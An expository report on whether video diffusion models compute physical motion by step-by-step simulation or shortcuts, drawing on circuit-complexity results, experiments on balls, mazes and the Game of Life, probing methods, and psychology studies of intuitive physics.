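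Turing-completeness alone doesn't rule out a general shortcut, because the automaton might need exponentially many rows to imitate a short computation. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later found a construction that needs only polynomially many. Finding the colour of one cell after n rows is therefore P-complete, so a general shortcut like the one for Rule 90 would let shallow circuits solve every problem in P.

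The rule is easy to learn, and the only hard part is predicting a later row without computing the rows in between. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) trained a small network on rows of 32 cells, and the network then predicted the next row perfectly on longer rows too.

Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that a computer can also be built from billiard balls that bounce off each other and off fixed walls without losing energy. A ball at a certain place and time stands for 1, and no ball stands for 0. Suppose paths A and B cross. If balls arrive on both at once, they collide and leave on new paths, so a ball on one of the new paths means "A and B". If a ball arrives only on A, it continues straight, so a ball farther along A means "A and not B". If a ball is sent down A every time, a ball at that same point means "not B". AND and NOT are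 enough to build any logic circuit, and walls steer the balls from one gate to the next. Predicting whether a ball will be at a given spot at the end means finding the output of the circuit.

A real table wouldn't compute for long, because round balls magnify errors each time they collide. If each collision multiplied an error by ten, an error of a millionth of a ball's width would grow to a whole ball's width after six collisions. The construction shows that, if TC and P differ, no shallow method can predict the balls in every case. It doesn't show that balls in ordinary footage move in such intricate ways.

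### The theorem about diffusion

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to machine learning in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. (Yuxi Liu, the first author, is not the Liu who co-wrote *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*.) They call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it isn't. They hypothesize that for many important tasks, including physical simulation, adding parallel computation won't be enough, and models will need more sequential steps. They compare a stack of easy Sudokus with one hard one. Both may take the same total work, but extra helpers speed up only the stack.

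Extra denoising steps mostly don't give a diffusion model more sequential computation. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any problem that a diffusion model can solve with a network in TC⁰ is itself in TC⁰, even if the model takes infinitely many denoising steps.

The reason is easiest to see when the opening frames settle everything that follows, as they do for ideal billiard balls. The network receives the noisy mixture z_s = (1 − s) z₀ + s ε and estimates v = ε − z₀. Only one clip z₀ is correct here, so a perfect estimate of v gives that clip immediately:

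z₀ = z_s − s v.

This works even at the first step, where s = 1 and the mixture is pure noise. To estimate v perfectly, the network must compute every collision in its first pass, which leaves nothing for the other 49 passes of a 50-step run to compute. Diaz Chao and colleagues, three of whom were also on the earlier team, prove this version of the theorem.

Usually many different clips would be acceptable, and the general proof has to allow for that. It starts from a bound by Gen Li and Yuling Yan on how far the model's clips can differ, as a probability distribution, from the correct ones:

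difference ≤ c · ( d (log T)³ / T + e √(log T) ).

T is the number of denoising steps and c is a constant. The intrinsic dimension, d, is roughly the number of independent ways correct clips can vary. Finally, e is the network's average error in estimating the score, which carries the same information as v.

The first term shrinks as T grows. If d stays the same for larger problems and e is small enough, some fixed T brings the total below one half, so the model is right more than half the time. A fixed number of passes through a fixed number of layers is still a fixed depth. To remove the remaining randomness, the proof uses a majority vote among many copies run in parallel from different noise. With 100 yes-or-no inputs and a model that is right 60% of the time, about 3,500 copies are enough for some choice of noise to give the right answer on every possible input. The proof shows that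 this choice exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

Liu and colleagues point out that real diffusion models also stop improving after a modest number of steps. Image quality levels off at around 300 steps, and a model that estimates depth from photographs does about as well with 5 steps as with 100.

### Does an imperfect network escape?

The theorem requires an accurate network, and no shallow network can be accurate enough on an inherently serial problem once the problem is large. A real model of colliding balls may therefore fall outside the theorem, so it might still be able to use its denoising steps to compute. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025) proves that this is possible in principle. If the network doesn't have to match any score, the denoising process can imitate any computer. In the proof, a force field moves a point around a high-dimensional space, and the point's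 coordinates serve as the computer's memory.

Training pushes a network towards accurate denoising, and there is no obvious reason why that would produce such a design. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* argues that continuous diffusion can reach the next level up, TC¹, where depth grows like log n. But its argument is about what a model could compute with suitable weights, and doesn't show that training finds them.

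Zhang and colleagues object that trained models rarely match the score exactly, and they prove a similar limit without assuming an exact match. They assume instead that the network is smooth, meaning that a change in its input changes its output by at most L times as much. Each of K denoising steps then moves the image only about 1/K of the way, which is too little to record a new intermediate result. A computer can guess the whole denoising run at once and correct all the steps in parallel, much as Gonzalez and colleagues did for physical trajectories. The number of rounds of correction needed is proportional to L and doesn't depend on K.

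Zhang and colleagues estimated L at about 400 for one of their trained models, and it stopped growing as the problems got larger, as the proof requires. But a limit of several hundred rounds hardly restricts a model that takes 50 or 100 steps, so the proof can't explain why such a model fails. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is large and the smoothness condition is strong.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence. An image showed five lines that swapped places for up to 50 stages, and the model had to colour each line correctly along its whole length. This is the five-object shuffle drawn as a picture. Ordinary flow matching got all five lines right for an average of 7.66 stages with 6 denoising steps, and stayed below 8 with up to 50 steps. They then trained a model that also received its own latest guess at the finished image, a method called self-conditioning.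 The guess can change completely from one step to the next, so the model can use it as a scratchpad. With 10 steps, this model averaged 49.84 stages out of 50. They haven't shown that self-conditioning gives similar gains in video.

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that video models solve mazes across their denoising steps. This result may also be compatible with the limit, because narrowing down several candidate paths may take much less serial depth than following 50 swaps.

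### Colliding balls and the Game of Life

Diaz Chao and colleagues tested the idea on video models adapted from Wan2.1, which they trained on clips of identical balls moving without friction in a box. Some clips had five balls, which kept hitting each other, and others had one. A formula can give a single ball's position however often it bounces off the walls, but when there are five, each collision between balls changes which collisions come next. Longer clips therefore have a longer chain of dependent events with five balls, but not with one.

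The test takes the balls' positions and speeds from the generated video, runs a simulator forward five frames from there, and compares the result with the model's frames. A model can therefore score well even if its balls drift from the true path, as long as they keep obeying the physical law, so chaos does little to explain a bad score.

With one ball, joint and autoregressive generation did about equally well at every length. With five balls, joint generation got worse as clips grew longer, while the error of autoregressive generation stayed low and nearly flat. The joint models made balls pass through each other, merge, split or swap colours far more often than the autoregressive ones did. Increasing the number of denoising steps from 10 to about 50 helped, but increasing it further to 200 brought no consistent gain. Making the network deeper helped more than making it wider, up to about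 30 layers. Generating the clip in blocks also helped, and smaller blocks generally helped more.

The joint models had enough total computation, because the computation in attention grows with the square of the clip's length, while a simulator's grows only in proportion to it. So the pattern fits a shortage of serial depth quite well. It also fits the simpler explanation that one short step is easier to learn than a long chain.

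*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) gives some support to the simpler explanation. One of its tests used the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The grid was 8 × 8 with its edges joined. Each model saw eight frames and had to predict the next eight, and a prediction counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right.

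They trained a small diffusion model and generated frames from the same weights in two ways, each with eight passes through the network.

| World | All frames together | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Freely moving billiard balls | 99.2% | 100% |
| Game of Life | 42.2% | 99.9% |

The network had plainly learned the rule of Life, but in joint generation it often failed to apply it eight times in a row. In principle, eight passes would have been enough, each extending the correct part of the clip by one frame. Guo and Liu conclude that the network doesn't learn this method in training. Generating the frames in order still got 99.1% when each frame was two rule steps after the last, but at four steps per frame both joint and in-order generation failed in most cases.

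The strict scoring mattered because a convolutional network (one that looks at small neighbourhoods of cells) got 96.3% of cells right on rules it hadn't seen in training, but completed only 18.9% of continuations correctly. The models were tiny, and the diffusion model had only 196,000 parameters. There seems to be no published test in which a large released video model runs Rule 110 or the Game of Life for hundreds of steps.

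Other researchers have begun to design around the problem. *K2V* (2026) assumes the theorem holds and generates a few keyframes one after another, each based on the last. An ordinary joint model then fills in the frames between them, which can be done much more in parallel.

### Objects that go out of sight

An autoregressive model runs its network again for every frame or block, so its serial depth grows with the length of the clip. This seems to give it enough depth for calculations that must be done step by step. Liu and colleagues agree that moving a complete state forward takes little computation. If a model has the position and velocity of every ball, it only has to apply the law of motion once more to get the next frame.

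A video model faces a long calculation when it loses part of the state. Suppose a board covers half of a pool table. Several balls roll under it and collide out of sight for three seconds, then one comes out. To place that ball correctly, a model that hasn't kept track of the hidden balls must go back to the last frame in which they were visible and work through every collision since then. It has to do this with only the depth available for producing a single frame. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to track hidden objects, because it rewards the model only for getting the next frame right. They suggest this may explain some of the physical mistakes in generated video.

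That explanation is plausible but untested. It does show that autoregression adds useful depth only when each frame passes on the intermediate results. Frames record the positions of visible balls, but the model has to store the positions of hidden ones somewhere else, such as in parts of the latent that don't visibly affect the footage. Diaz Chao and colleagues avoided this issue by keeping all the balls in view. They also warn that generating frames in order won't help with tasks such as mazes and puzzles if the steps of the solution don't follow the order of the frames.

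### Arithmetic on a simulated terminal

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, tried to make a video model act as a computer. They started from Wan2.1 and trained it on recordings of text terminals, including about 50,000 scripted sessions of arithmetic in Python. The model takes the first screen and a description of what the user types, then draws what the terminal would show next. They then tested several models on 100 arithmetic problems not in the training set.

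| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 2% |
| Terminal model trained from Wan2.1 | 4% |
| Sora 2 | 71% |

More informative prompts raised the terminal model's arithmetic score from 4% to 83%. Zhuge and colleagues rightly don't count this as arithmetic, because about half of the arithmetic captions in training included the correct answer. The model had learned to copy an answer from the prompt, and a better prompt can supply one. They suspect that something similar could explain Sora 2's score, if a language model rewrote the prompt and did the calculation before the video model started. Stronger training could also explain the score, and they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

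The 83% shows that the terminal model could usually draw a number when it had one, so trouble drawing digits doesn't explain the 4%. The theorem about diffusion doesn't explain it either, because addition and multiplication are in TC⁰, which means a network with a fixed number of layers could do them exactly. This model still didn't learn to, so a proof that a shallow method exists is only weak evidence that a video model will learn it.

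### A stadium at a fixed cost

The hardness results concern worst cases and exact answers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Most footage contains only short chains of events, and 30 layers may be enough for a cup that falls off a table and rolls under a chair. TC⁰ also describes how depth grows as problems get larger, so it sets no limit on any one clip of a given length. Viewers rarely need an exact answer either. Accepting a rough answer doesn't always make a problem easier, because some P-complete problems stay P-complete even when the answer only has to be within a constant factor of the correct one. But no one has shown this for generating a splash that looks right.

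*World Models*, a 2026 essay by De Witte and the newsletter author Packy McCormick, takes the optimistic view much further. A game engine that simulates N football fans has to do work proportional to N, or to N² if every fan can affect every other. The essay claims that in a world model "the entire stadium is simulated as a fixed cost forward pass", because the network absorbed the patterns of the world in training. De Witte has a commercial interest in this claim because his company, General Intuition, builds world models from video game clips and has raised $133.7 million in seed funding.

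A network of a given size does the same amount of arithmetic for a frame of an empty stadium as for a full one, so it can't simulate an unlimited number of fans individually. At 1280 × 720 pixels, for example, each slice of HunyuanVideo 1.5's latent covers about four frames and has 3,600 positions with 32 numbers at each, or 115,200 numbers in total. For a crowd of 50,000, that is about two numbers per fan, even if none are used for the pitch. A model working with a latent like this has to treat most of the crowd as texture rather than follow each fan.

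If the colour and movement of a crowd follow simple rules of their own, a network can learn those rules and skip the individuals. This coarse-graining would be good enough for a film, and a game engine can save computation in the same way by drawing distant fans as a moving pattern. De Witte calls this "computing the uncomputable", but the network saves computation by leaving most of the calculation out. An engineer who wants to know where a crowd of 50,000 will jam on its way to the exits would have to check that the jams don't depend on what the network left out.

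## What evidence would tell a shortcut from a step-by-step simulation?

In the 2-metre fall, the step-by-step simulator, the school formula and the program that averages recorded falls all land the ball between the same two frames at 30 frames per second, so no viewer could tell which program made the footage. To tell them apart, we need either a case where the programs would produce different footage or a way to examine the calculation itself.

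The table lists six such tests. For each, it gives the result expected if a video model uses step-by-step simulation, an exact shortcut or a heuristic, and explains how the result could mislead.

| Test | Step-by-step simulation | Exact shortcut | Heuristic | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go beyond the training range | Correct, if its update rule still holds there | Correct | Wrong, often in the direction of familiar footage | The training footage may have included the case |
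| Change the cause midway through a clip | Later frames change correctly and earlier ones stay the same | Correct, if the model restarts the formula at the edit | Motion returns to a familiar pattern | Joint generation can also change the earlier frames |
| Change the duration, time step or amount of computation | Longer events need more computation, and smaller steps reduce the error | Little change | Error depends on how familiar the case is | Extra denoising steps improve the picture too |
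| Lengthen the chain of dependent events | Accuracy holds until serial depth runs out | Accuracy holds much further, but only in systems that have a shortcut | Accuracy falls as chains become less familiar | Long chains are also harder to learn |
| Read internal states, then alter them | Altering one moment changes every later moment | Altering one moment changes only that moment | No consistent physical effect | The network may not use a quantity that researchers can read |
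| Fine-tune on a related quantity, such as force | A few examples are enough for new cases | May fail, if the shortcut bypasses force | Fits the examples but fails on new cases | Enough fine-tuning can teach the quantity from scratch |

### Unfamiliar cases and edited clips

Success out of distribution shows that a model has captured the law in some form, but as with the fall on Mars, the model could succeed by using the formula or by simulating each step. With a released model, it is hard to rule out even copying from the training data. A model that gets lunar gravity right may have trained on film of astronauts on the Moon, which is widely available online.

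Failure is also ambiguous, because a model that simulates step by step may have learned a bad rule. Suppose a network computes each state from the last, but learned its update rule from drops of up to 2 metres, where the ball never exceeds 6.3 metres per second. In a drop from 5 metres, the ball passes that speed less than halfway down, and the rule may be wrong from then on. The failures that Kang and colleagues found at untrained speeds could, taken alone, come from such a rule. A fairer test for step-by-step simulation would use a new sequence in which every moment resembles the training data. If the training clips last two seconds, for example, the test could be a minute of a ball bouncing round a box at ordinary speeds. A good update rule would work as well in the last second as in the first, but a program that copies whole clips would have no minute-long clip to copy.

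Editing a clip midway tests something similar. Suppose a hand stops the falling ball after 0.4 seconds and immediately lets go. The ball is then 1.215 metres up and starts again from rest, so it should land at 0.898 seconds. A simulator gets this right by setting the speed to zero and continuing. A program that uses the formula also gets it right if it applies the formula again to the remaining height. A program that copies whole falls still lands the ball at about 0.64 seconds.

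With an autoregressive model, a researcher can replace the latest few frames, enough to show the ball's new speed, and let the model continue. With a joint model, the researcher has to hold the edited frames fixed while the model fills in the rest. The model may then change what happened before the edit, perhaps by starting the ball lower. The clip could still obey the law in every frame, so this change isn't a physical error.

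### Looking for the steps

The simple simulator lands the ball about half a time step late. A video model that made one such update per frame would land its balls about 17 milliseconds late at 30 frames per second and 8 milliseconds late at 60. That pattern would be good evidence of stepping, unless the training footage came from an engine with the same delay. Finding no delay would be very weak evidence against stepping, because a slightly better update, which also lowers the ball by ½gδ² each time, has no error when the ball falls with constant acceleration.

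Researchers could also use serial depth to compare two systems that look alike when only one has a known shortcut, such as Rules 90 and 30. A network that has eight rounds of computation and simulates one step per round could predict up to eight rows ahead under either rule. If it had learned to jump by powers of two, it could reach any row up to 255 under Rule 90, but nobody knows a comparable method for Rule 30. Predicting much further ahead under Rule 90 than under Rule 30 would therefore suggest a shortcut, while similar limits would suggest step-by-step simulation. The researchers would first have to check that the network predicts a single row equally well under both rules, because one may be easier to learn. Diaz Chao and colleagues use the same logic when they compare one ball with five.

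### Reading a state doesn't show that the network uses it

Researchers often look for physical quantities inside a network with a linear probe, a linear predictor trained to read a quantity from the network's internal activations. Even if a probe reads a falling ball's speed accurately on new clips, that does not by itself show that the network calculates speed and uses it to move the ball. When every ball starts from rest, speed is 9.81 times the elapsed time, so it rises in proportion to the frame number. A transformer receives each token's place in the clip as part of its input, so the probe could read speed perfectly from that information even if the network had learned nothing about falling.

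Varying the starting speeds removes this coincidence, but others may remain. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that several different descriptions of a system can be read from the same activations, and an ordinary probe can't show which one the model uses. A video model also has to draw the ball in every frame, so it needs the ball's position in each one, whatever method it uses. Finding all those positions inside the network therefore doesn't show that the model computed each one from the one before.

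Altering the state is more informative. Suppose researchers find where the network holds the ball's height at 0.3 seconds and raise that value by 10 centimetres. In a step-by-step simulation, every later height depends on this one, so the ball stays 10 centimetres too high for the rest of its fall. If the network uses the formula instead, it calculates each height separately from the release height and the elapsed time, so only the altered frame changes. This is the cleanest way to tell an exact shortcut from stepping, but it's hard to do well. The alteration may have no effect because the network holds a second copy of the height elsewhere, or it may push the activations into a range where the network produces nonsense.

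A probe can also miss a simulation because it tests for the wrong description of the objects. People seem to reason about collisions with simplified shapes, and *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) investigates how coarse those shapes are. If a video model simplified objects in the same way, a probe for exact outlines would find nothing even if the model were simulating the physics step by step.

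### Asking for the force

Vafa and colleagues test a model without looking inside the network. They fine-tune it, meaning they train it briefly, on a new task that depends on the same underlying state as the original task. They compare this change of task to the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the geometry of its orbit, while Newton's law gave the force on the planet and could answer many other questions. A model that has organised its knowledge around masses, distances and velocities should need only a few examples to learn the force, because the force follows directly from those quantities.

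In the more general version, the researchers invent many small tasks whose correct answers depend only on the state. They check whether the fine-tuned model gives similar answers for inputs that share a state and different answers for inputs that don't. Their orbit-predicting transformer failed both versions.

A model could fail in this way without using a heuristic. For a single planet circling a star, Kepler's geometry is an exact shortcut, and a model that had learned it could predict every orbit without representing force. Success can also mislead, because fine-tuning might teach the model about force from scratch. To check for this, researchers can train an untrained network on the same examples. If it does just as well, the original training contributed little.

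### How psychologists tested people

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people for more than fifty years, and until recently they could observe very little of the brain's calculations.

*Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971) measured how long eight adults took to decide whether two line drawings showed the same shape. They saw 1,600 pairs of drawings, and each object was made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. When the shapes matched, people took about 1 second if the two views had the same orientation and between 4 and 6 seconds if they differed by 180 degrees. The time rose linearly with the angle, as though people were turning the object in their heads at roughly 60 degrees per second.

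In principle, someone could take a shortcut by describing each arm as a series of turns and comparing the two descriptions, which would take the same time at any angle. Shepard and Metzler tried to block easier shortcuts by choosing unfamiliar shapes and using mirror images for the pairs that didn't match, so that no single feature would reveal the answer. They also found that rotating an object in depth took no longer than rotating the drawing flat on the page, although rotation in depth changes the drawing far more.

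The straight line shows that the work grows with the angle, but not what the work is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rival explanations. Some researchers thought people compared the objects piece by piece instead of rotating them whole. Just and Carpenter tracked people's eyes during the task and proposed an explanation based on eye movements.

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) used people's errors as evidence instead. It proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", which predicts by "recursively applying elementary physical rules over short time intervals". This is nearly the same as this report's definition of step-by-step simulation, but with some noise added because people don't see exactly where everything is.

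In one experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. A model shifted the blocks in each tower slightly at random, added a light push, ran a physics engine and averaged the results over many runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. The correlation was only 0.64 for an engine that started from the exact positions, largely because it failed to predict people's mistakes. For example, both people and the noisy model rated one delicately balanced tower among the least stable, although it would have stood. Rules based on features such as the tower's height fitted people's ratings less well, both here and in four further experiments with heavy blocks, obstacles and bumped tables.

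This is strong evidence against simple rules of that kind. It is weaker evidence for step-by-step simulation, because the researchers compared answers without observing the process that produced them. Any method that correctly predicted which of the slightly shifted towers would fall, including an exact shortcut if one existed, would have matched people just as well.

*Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2019) tested people for errors that a physics engine should never make. An engine can misplace a block, but it shouldn't lose, add or change one. In one experiment, 100 people saw a tower and picked its collapsed remains from four pictures. The wrong pictures had blocks missing, added or changed, yet people averaged only 6.33 correct answers out of 14. An engine also moves everything forward together, so it should keep events in order.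 In another experiment, 60 people watched the start of two chains of events, such as balls rolling down separate ramps, and judged which ball would reach the ground first. They averaged 4.77 correct answers out of 12, which is worse than guessing. The researchers designed these scenes to fool people, but they argue that a simulator should get any such scene right.

In the last experiment, a cannonball flew towards a falling pink sphere. People judged how likely the sphere was to land on the grass, and how likely the cannonball was to hit the sphere and the sphere then to land on the grass. On average, they rated the second outcome 7 percentage points more likely than the first. Logically, it can't be more likely, and nobody could get such a result by running a set of simulations and counting outcomes. The effect held up in *Broken physics* (2020), which reports three experiments with 340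 people in total. Oddly, people in the 2019 study who said they had pictured the scene made larger errors than those who said they had used rules.

### Partial simulation

One reply, from *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, is that people simulate only the things that seem relevant. Someone asked about the sphere alone may leave out the cannonball, then include it when asked about a collision. The two answers come from different simulations, so they needn't agree. But a theory that lets people leave things out can explain many errors after the fact, so it needs to predict what they will leave out.

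Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) made such a prediction in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*. In their model, a person imagines a ball dropping through a field of obstacles and notes an obstacle only when the imagined ball gets close to it. Participants predicted which of five buckets the ball would land in, and the researchers then tested their memory of where individual obstacles had been.

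Some obstacles would deflect the ball without changing which bucket it landed in. People remembered these obstacles well, though a mind that stored only what mattered to the answer should have forgotten them. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with people's memory, compared with −0.65 for a rival model in which people keep only the objects that improve the prediction. Of the experiments on people described here, this one comes closest to detecting intermediate stages, because people kept traces of events they didn't need to report. It still doesn't show that people simulate in small time steps, since they could jump from one collision to the next, using something like a formula for each stretch of free fall.

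People can also simulate very few moving objects at once. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman asked people to imagine the continued motion of bouncing balls that had vanished from the screen. People judged one ball's landing well. With two balls, their responses best fitted a model that moves one ball at a time. Harvard's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) adds that offering them money made no difference. If people imagine objects moving one at a time, it is less surprising that Ludwin-Peery's participants lost track of which ball would land first.

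People may also switch methods. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, asked students how far a cup of marbles had to tilt before the marbles poured out. Students guessed too high when the true angle was small and too low when it was large. A noisy simulation reproduced the high guesses, and a weighted sum of features such as marble size and cup shape reproduced the low ones. The researchers conclude that people simulate until it takes too long and then fall back on a rule. However, they inferred the simulation time from the angle by assuming that people imagine the cup turning at a constant speed. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating Heuristic and Simulation-Based Reasoning in Intuitive Physics*, argue that switching to a biased rule can be worthwhile if it saves enough effort. Battaglia and Tenenbaum had helped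 propose the intuitive physics engine ten years earlier. There is still no strong consensus on how people reason about physical events, according to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science.

### Which designs work on video models

Response time can't be used directly to test a video model, because the model does as much arithmetic for an easy clip as for a hard one of the same size. Researchers can instead measure how many layers or passes the model needs before its answer is right. If that number rises with the duration of the simulated fall, the result would parallel Shepard and Metzler's finding that people's response times rose in a straight line with the angle through which they had to mentally rotate an object. Both results would leave open what the extra processing consists of.

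The error tests are easy to apply to video models because they need only footage. We can count the blocks before and after a generated tower collapses, or check which of two balls lands first. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues inferred from lost objects that there was no simulation, but that inference is weaker for a video model, where a block could vanish because the network rendered it badly. Li and colleagues' approach also applies. If a model simulates short events and uses shortcuts for long ones, its errors should differ in kind, not just in size, once events pass some duration.

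Chen and colleagues' irrelevant obstacles are more promising, but the test should use an image generator instead of a video model. A video model must draw the ball hitting every obstacle, so finding those collisions in its activations wouldn't show that it needs them to work out where the ball ends up. An image generator can be given the opening picture and asked for the scene two seconds later, without drawing anything in between. If researchers found the intermediate bounces in its activations, and altering one of them there moved the ball's final position, that would be hard to explain without some kind of simulation. *Chain of Time* (2025) says it is unclear whether image generators step through a scene internally. Its own method has the generator draw the steps, as a series of pictures a short time apart.

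Researchers are better able to alter internal states in video models than psychologists are in people. Brain scans have identified regions that carry information about predicted physical states, but the programme for the Vision Sciences Society's *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines* still lists as an open question whether those regions are necessary for physical reasoning or only involved in it. With a video model, a researcher can run the same clip twice from the same random noise, change one internal value in the second run, and attribute every difference in the footage to that change.

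## Where in a video model is the motion worked out?

A video model's computation runs along three axes: layers, denoising steps and frames. In each pass, the latent goes through a stack of layers, 30 of them in the smallest version of Wan 2.1. A run of 50 denoising steps repeats that pass 50 times. The model generates the clip's frames either together or in order. Only the frames correspond to simulated time. Layer 20 runs after layer 10, and denoising step 20 runs after step 10, but neither represents a later moment in a ball's fall.

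A chain of small physical updates could still run along any of the three. For example, a joint model could compute the start of the fall in the first denoising steps and the landing in the last ones. Each possibility would leave different traces inside the network, and several groups looked for these traces in 2026.

### Several routes at once

Wiedemer and colleagues at Google suggested in 2025 that video models solve visual problems frame by frame, much as a language model writes out its reasoning line by line. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* argues that the models solve them across the denoising steps instead. Its main test model was a version of Wan 2.2 fine-tuned on a large collection of visual puzzles, including mazes, noughts and crosses, and balls that bounce towards a target.

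A half-denoised latent looks like static when decoded, so the researchers decoded the model's current guess at the finished clip. To get this guess, they followed the network's present estimate all the way to zero noise, rather than only a little way as in an ordinary step. The guess never appears in an ordinary run. It shows what the clip would look like if the estimate were exactly right.

Early guesses often contained several answers. In one maze, a robot took both the upper and lower routes, and the upper one faded over later steps. A plant that belonged on a shelf first moved towards four different shelves. In the puzzle closest to physics, the early guess showed a bouncing ball with an incomplete path and four possible end points, which later narrowed to the correct one. The researchers inspected 200 examples by hand and found competing candidates, side by side or overlaid, in 72% of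 them. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports the same patterns in a newer video model and in a model that generates images along with text. The image-and-text model draws the candidate routes in a still picture, so the pattern doesn't depend on having a sequence of frames.

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* compares this to a search that explores many branches and prunes the bad ones. Averaging probably explains part of it. Training on squared error pushes the network's guess towards the average of all the clips that fit the noisy latent. If the plant could go on any of four shelves, that average contains four faint plants, even if the network hasn't compared the options. The researchers reply that the candidates make sense for the task, unlike ordinary blur and ghosting, but an average of four sensible clips would also contain sensible candidates. Puzzles with only one correct answer are better evidence.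 A perfect network would show that answer in its first guess, so a wrong candidate that fades later suggests that the later passes helped solve the puzzle.

They also replaced the whole latent with fresh noise at one denoising step, which cut the model's benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing a single frame with noise at every step did much less harm, because the network could rebuild that frame from its neighbours. This counts against a strict frame-by-frame chain, in which ruining one frame should ruin every frame after it. But the test doesn't compare denoising steps and frames fairly, since the first kind of damage wipes out the whole clip and the second only a small part of it.

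Two results from the paper's appendix are more informative. Cutting the clips from about 100 frames to 17 lowered the score only to 0.663, which would be surprising if each frame were a necessary stage of the calculation. A version of the model adapted to run in 4 denoising steps instead of 50 still scored 0.605. This is a significant drop, as the researchers say, but Wan 2.2 scores 0.371 without the puzzle training, so the 4-step version kept most of the gain from training. Any chain of reasoning along the denoising steps therefore seems to be short.

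### An elf in a maze

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (*Video Models Reason Early*, 2026) measured how early in denoising a video model settles on a route through a maze. In each maze, an elf had to reach a gift without stepping into a lake. Their main model was Wan 2.2, run with 40 denoising steps. After each step, they decoded the model's guess at the final video, recorded which squares of the maze contained movement, and compared that pattern with the one in the finished clip. On 163 small mazes, the similarity was already 93% at step 5 and nearly perfect by step 10.

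They then added noise back partway through a run and let the model denoise again. The new route differed from the old one by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% for runs that started from different noise. The starting noise therefore largely determines the route. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* suggests that the model has more room to change its answer. It describes cases where the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and found that noise did the most damage around steps 20 to 30. The findings of He, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *VGI-Bench* are closer to Newman's. In their tests of everyday visual tasks, later steps mainly refined the early guess and seldom corrected its errors.

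Wan 2.2 reliably solved mazes with routes of up to 9 squares, but fewer than 10% of those with routes of 13 or more. The number of lakes made almost no difference. In some of the long mazes, the gift jumped to a square beside the elf, or a second elf appeared near the gift and collected it while the first stood stranded. A program that moved one elf one square at a time could run out of time, but it wouldn't move the gift or add a second elf. The clips look as though the ending (an elf at a gift) was in place before there was a legal way to reach it.

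Newman and colleagues got around the limit on clip length by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. On routes of 10 to 13 squares, success rose from 7% to 67%. Part of that gain came from abandoning unpromising runs early, which raised success to 16% on its own. They think the main obstacle was that a single clip is too short for the elf to walk that far, so the rest of the gain doesn't show that working in order made the model a better planner.

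### A basketball that stops in mid-air

In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the smallest Wan 2.1 model generates video of a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing, using 50 denoising steps. They first used the attention between video tokens and words in the prompt to map where the network was placing the "basketball" in each slice of the latent. At the first step the map was random. By the third it had several bright patches along the ball's eventual path, and by about the fifth there was usually one patch per slice.

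Each attention layer has several "heads", which compute their own weights in parallel. The Beijing researchers measured how quickly each head's map came to match the final path and how much the head contributed to the network's output. A small group of heads scored high on both, and switching them off made the ball's path collapse. Another group showed the path just as clearly but contributed little, and switching those heads off only shifted the start of the path slightly. From the maps alone, both groups would have appeared to plan the motion.

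The researchers next looked at attention between video tokens to see how the network chooses among the patches. It settled the slices out of order rather than working forwards from the first. In a failed clip, where the ball bounces in the air and then hangs there, slices 4, 8 and 10 settled before most others. At the second step, the leading candidate in slice 14 was a low position, which was physically reasonable. At the third step, a higher position overtook it, by 0.33 to 0.21 on the researchers' measure of how strongly candidates in different slices support each other. By then slice 10 had settled on a high position, with a score of 0.63, and this pulled slice 14 up.

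The researchers blame rotary position embedding, the network's method of encoding position, which weakens attention between places that are far apart in the picture. Each token therefore attends mostly to the same spot in other frames, and when a ball has moved a long way, its tokens attend too little to the ball in those frames. The researchers report the same mechanism in the two other failed clips they show.

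If that is right, weakening the effect should help, but only while the path is forming. The researchers weakened it during the first five steps and tested the result on VideoPhy, a benchmark of 343 prompts about interacting objects and fluids. The share of clips judged physically sensible rose from 29% to 40% without retraining. Fine-tuning on videos of physical events gave 36%. Rewriting the prompts alone did better than either, at 44%, and combining the rewritten prompts with the change to attention gave 59%. So the flaw appears to be real, but it accounts for only some of the bad physics.

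### Is the blurry early version better?

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physics in 2-Steps* that a model often gets the motion right early in denoising and then spoils it while adding detail. They ran the same model twice from the same opening picture, once with 50 denoising steps and once with only two very large ones. The two-step clip was blurry, but it often scored higher on Physics-IQ, the benchmark of filmed experiments.

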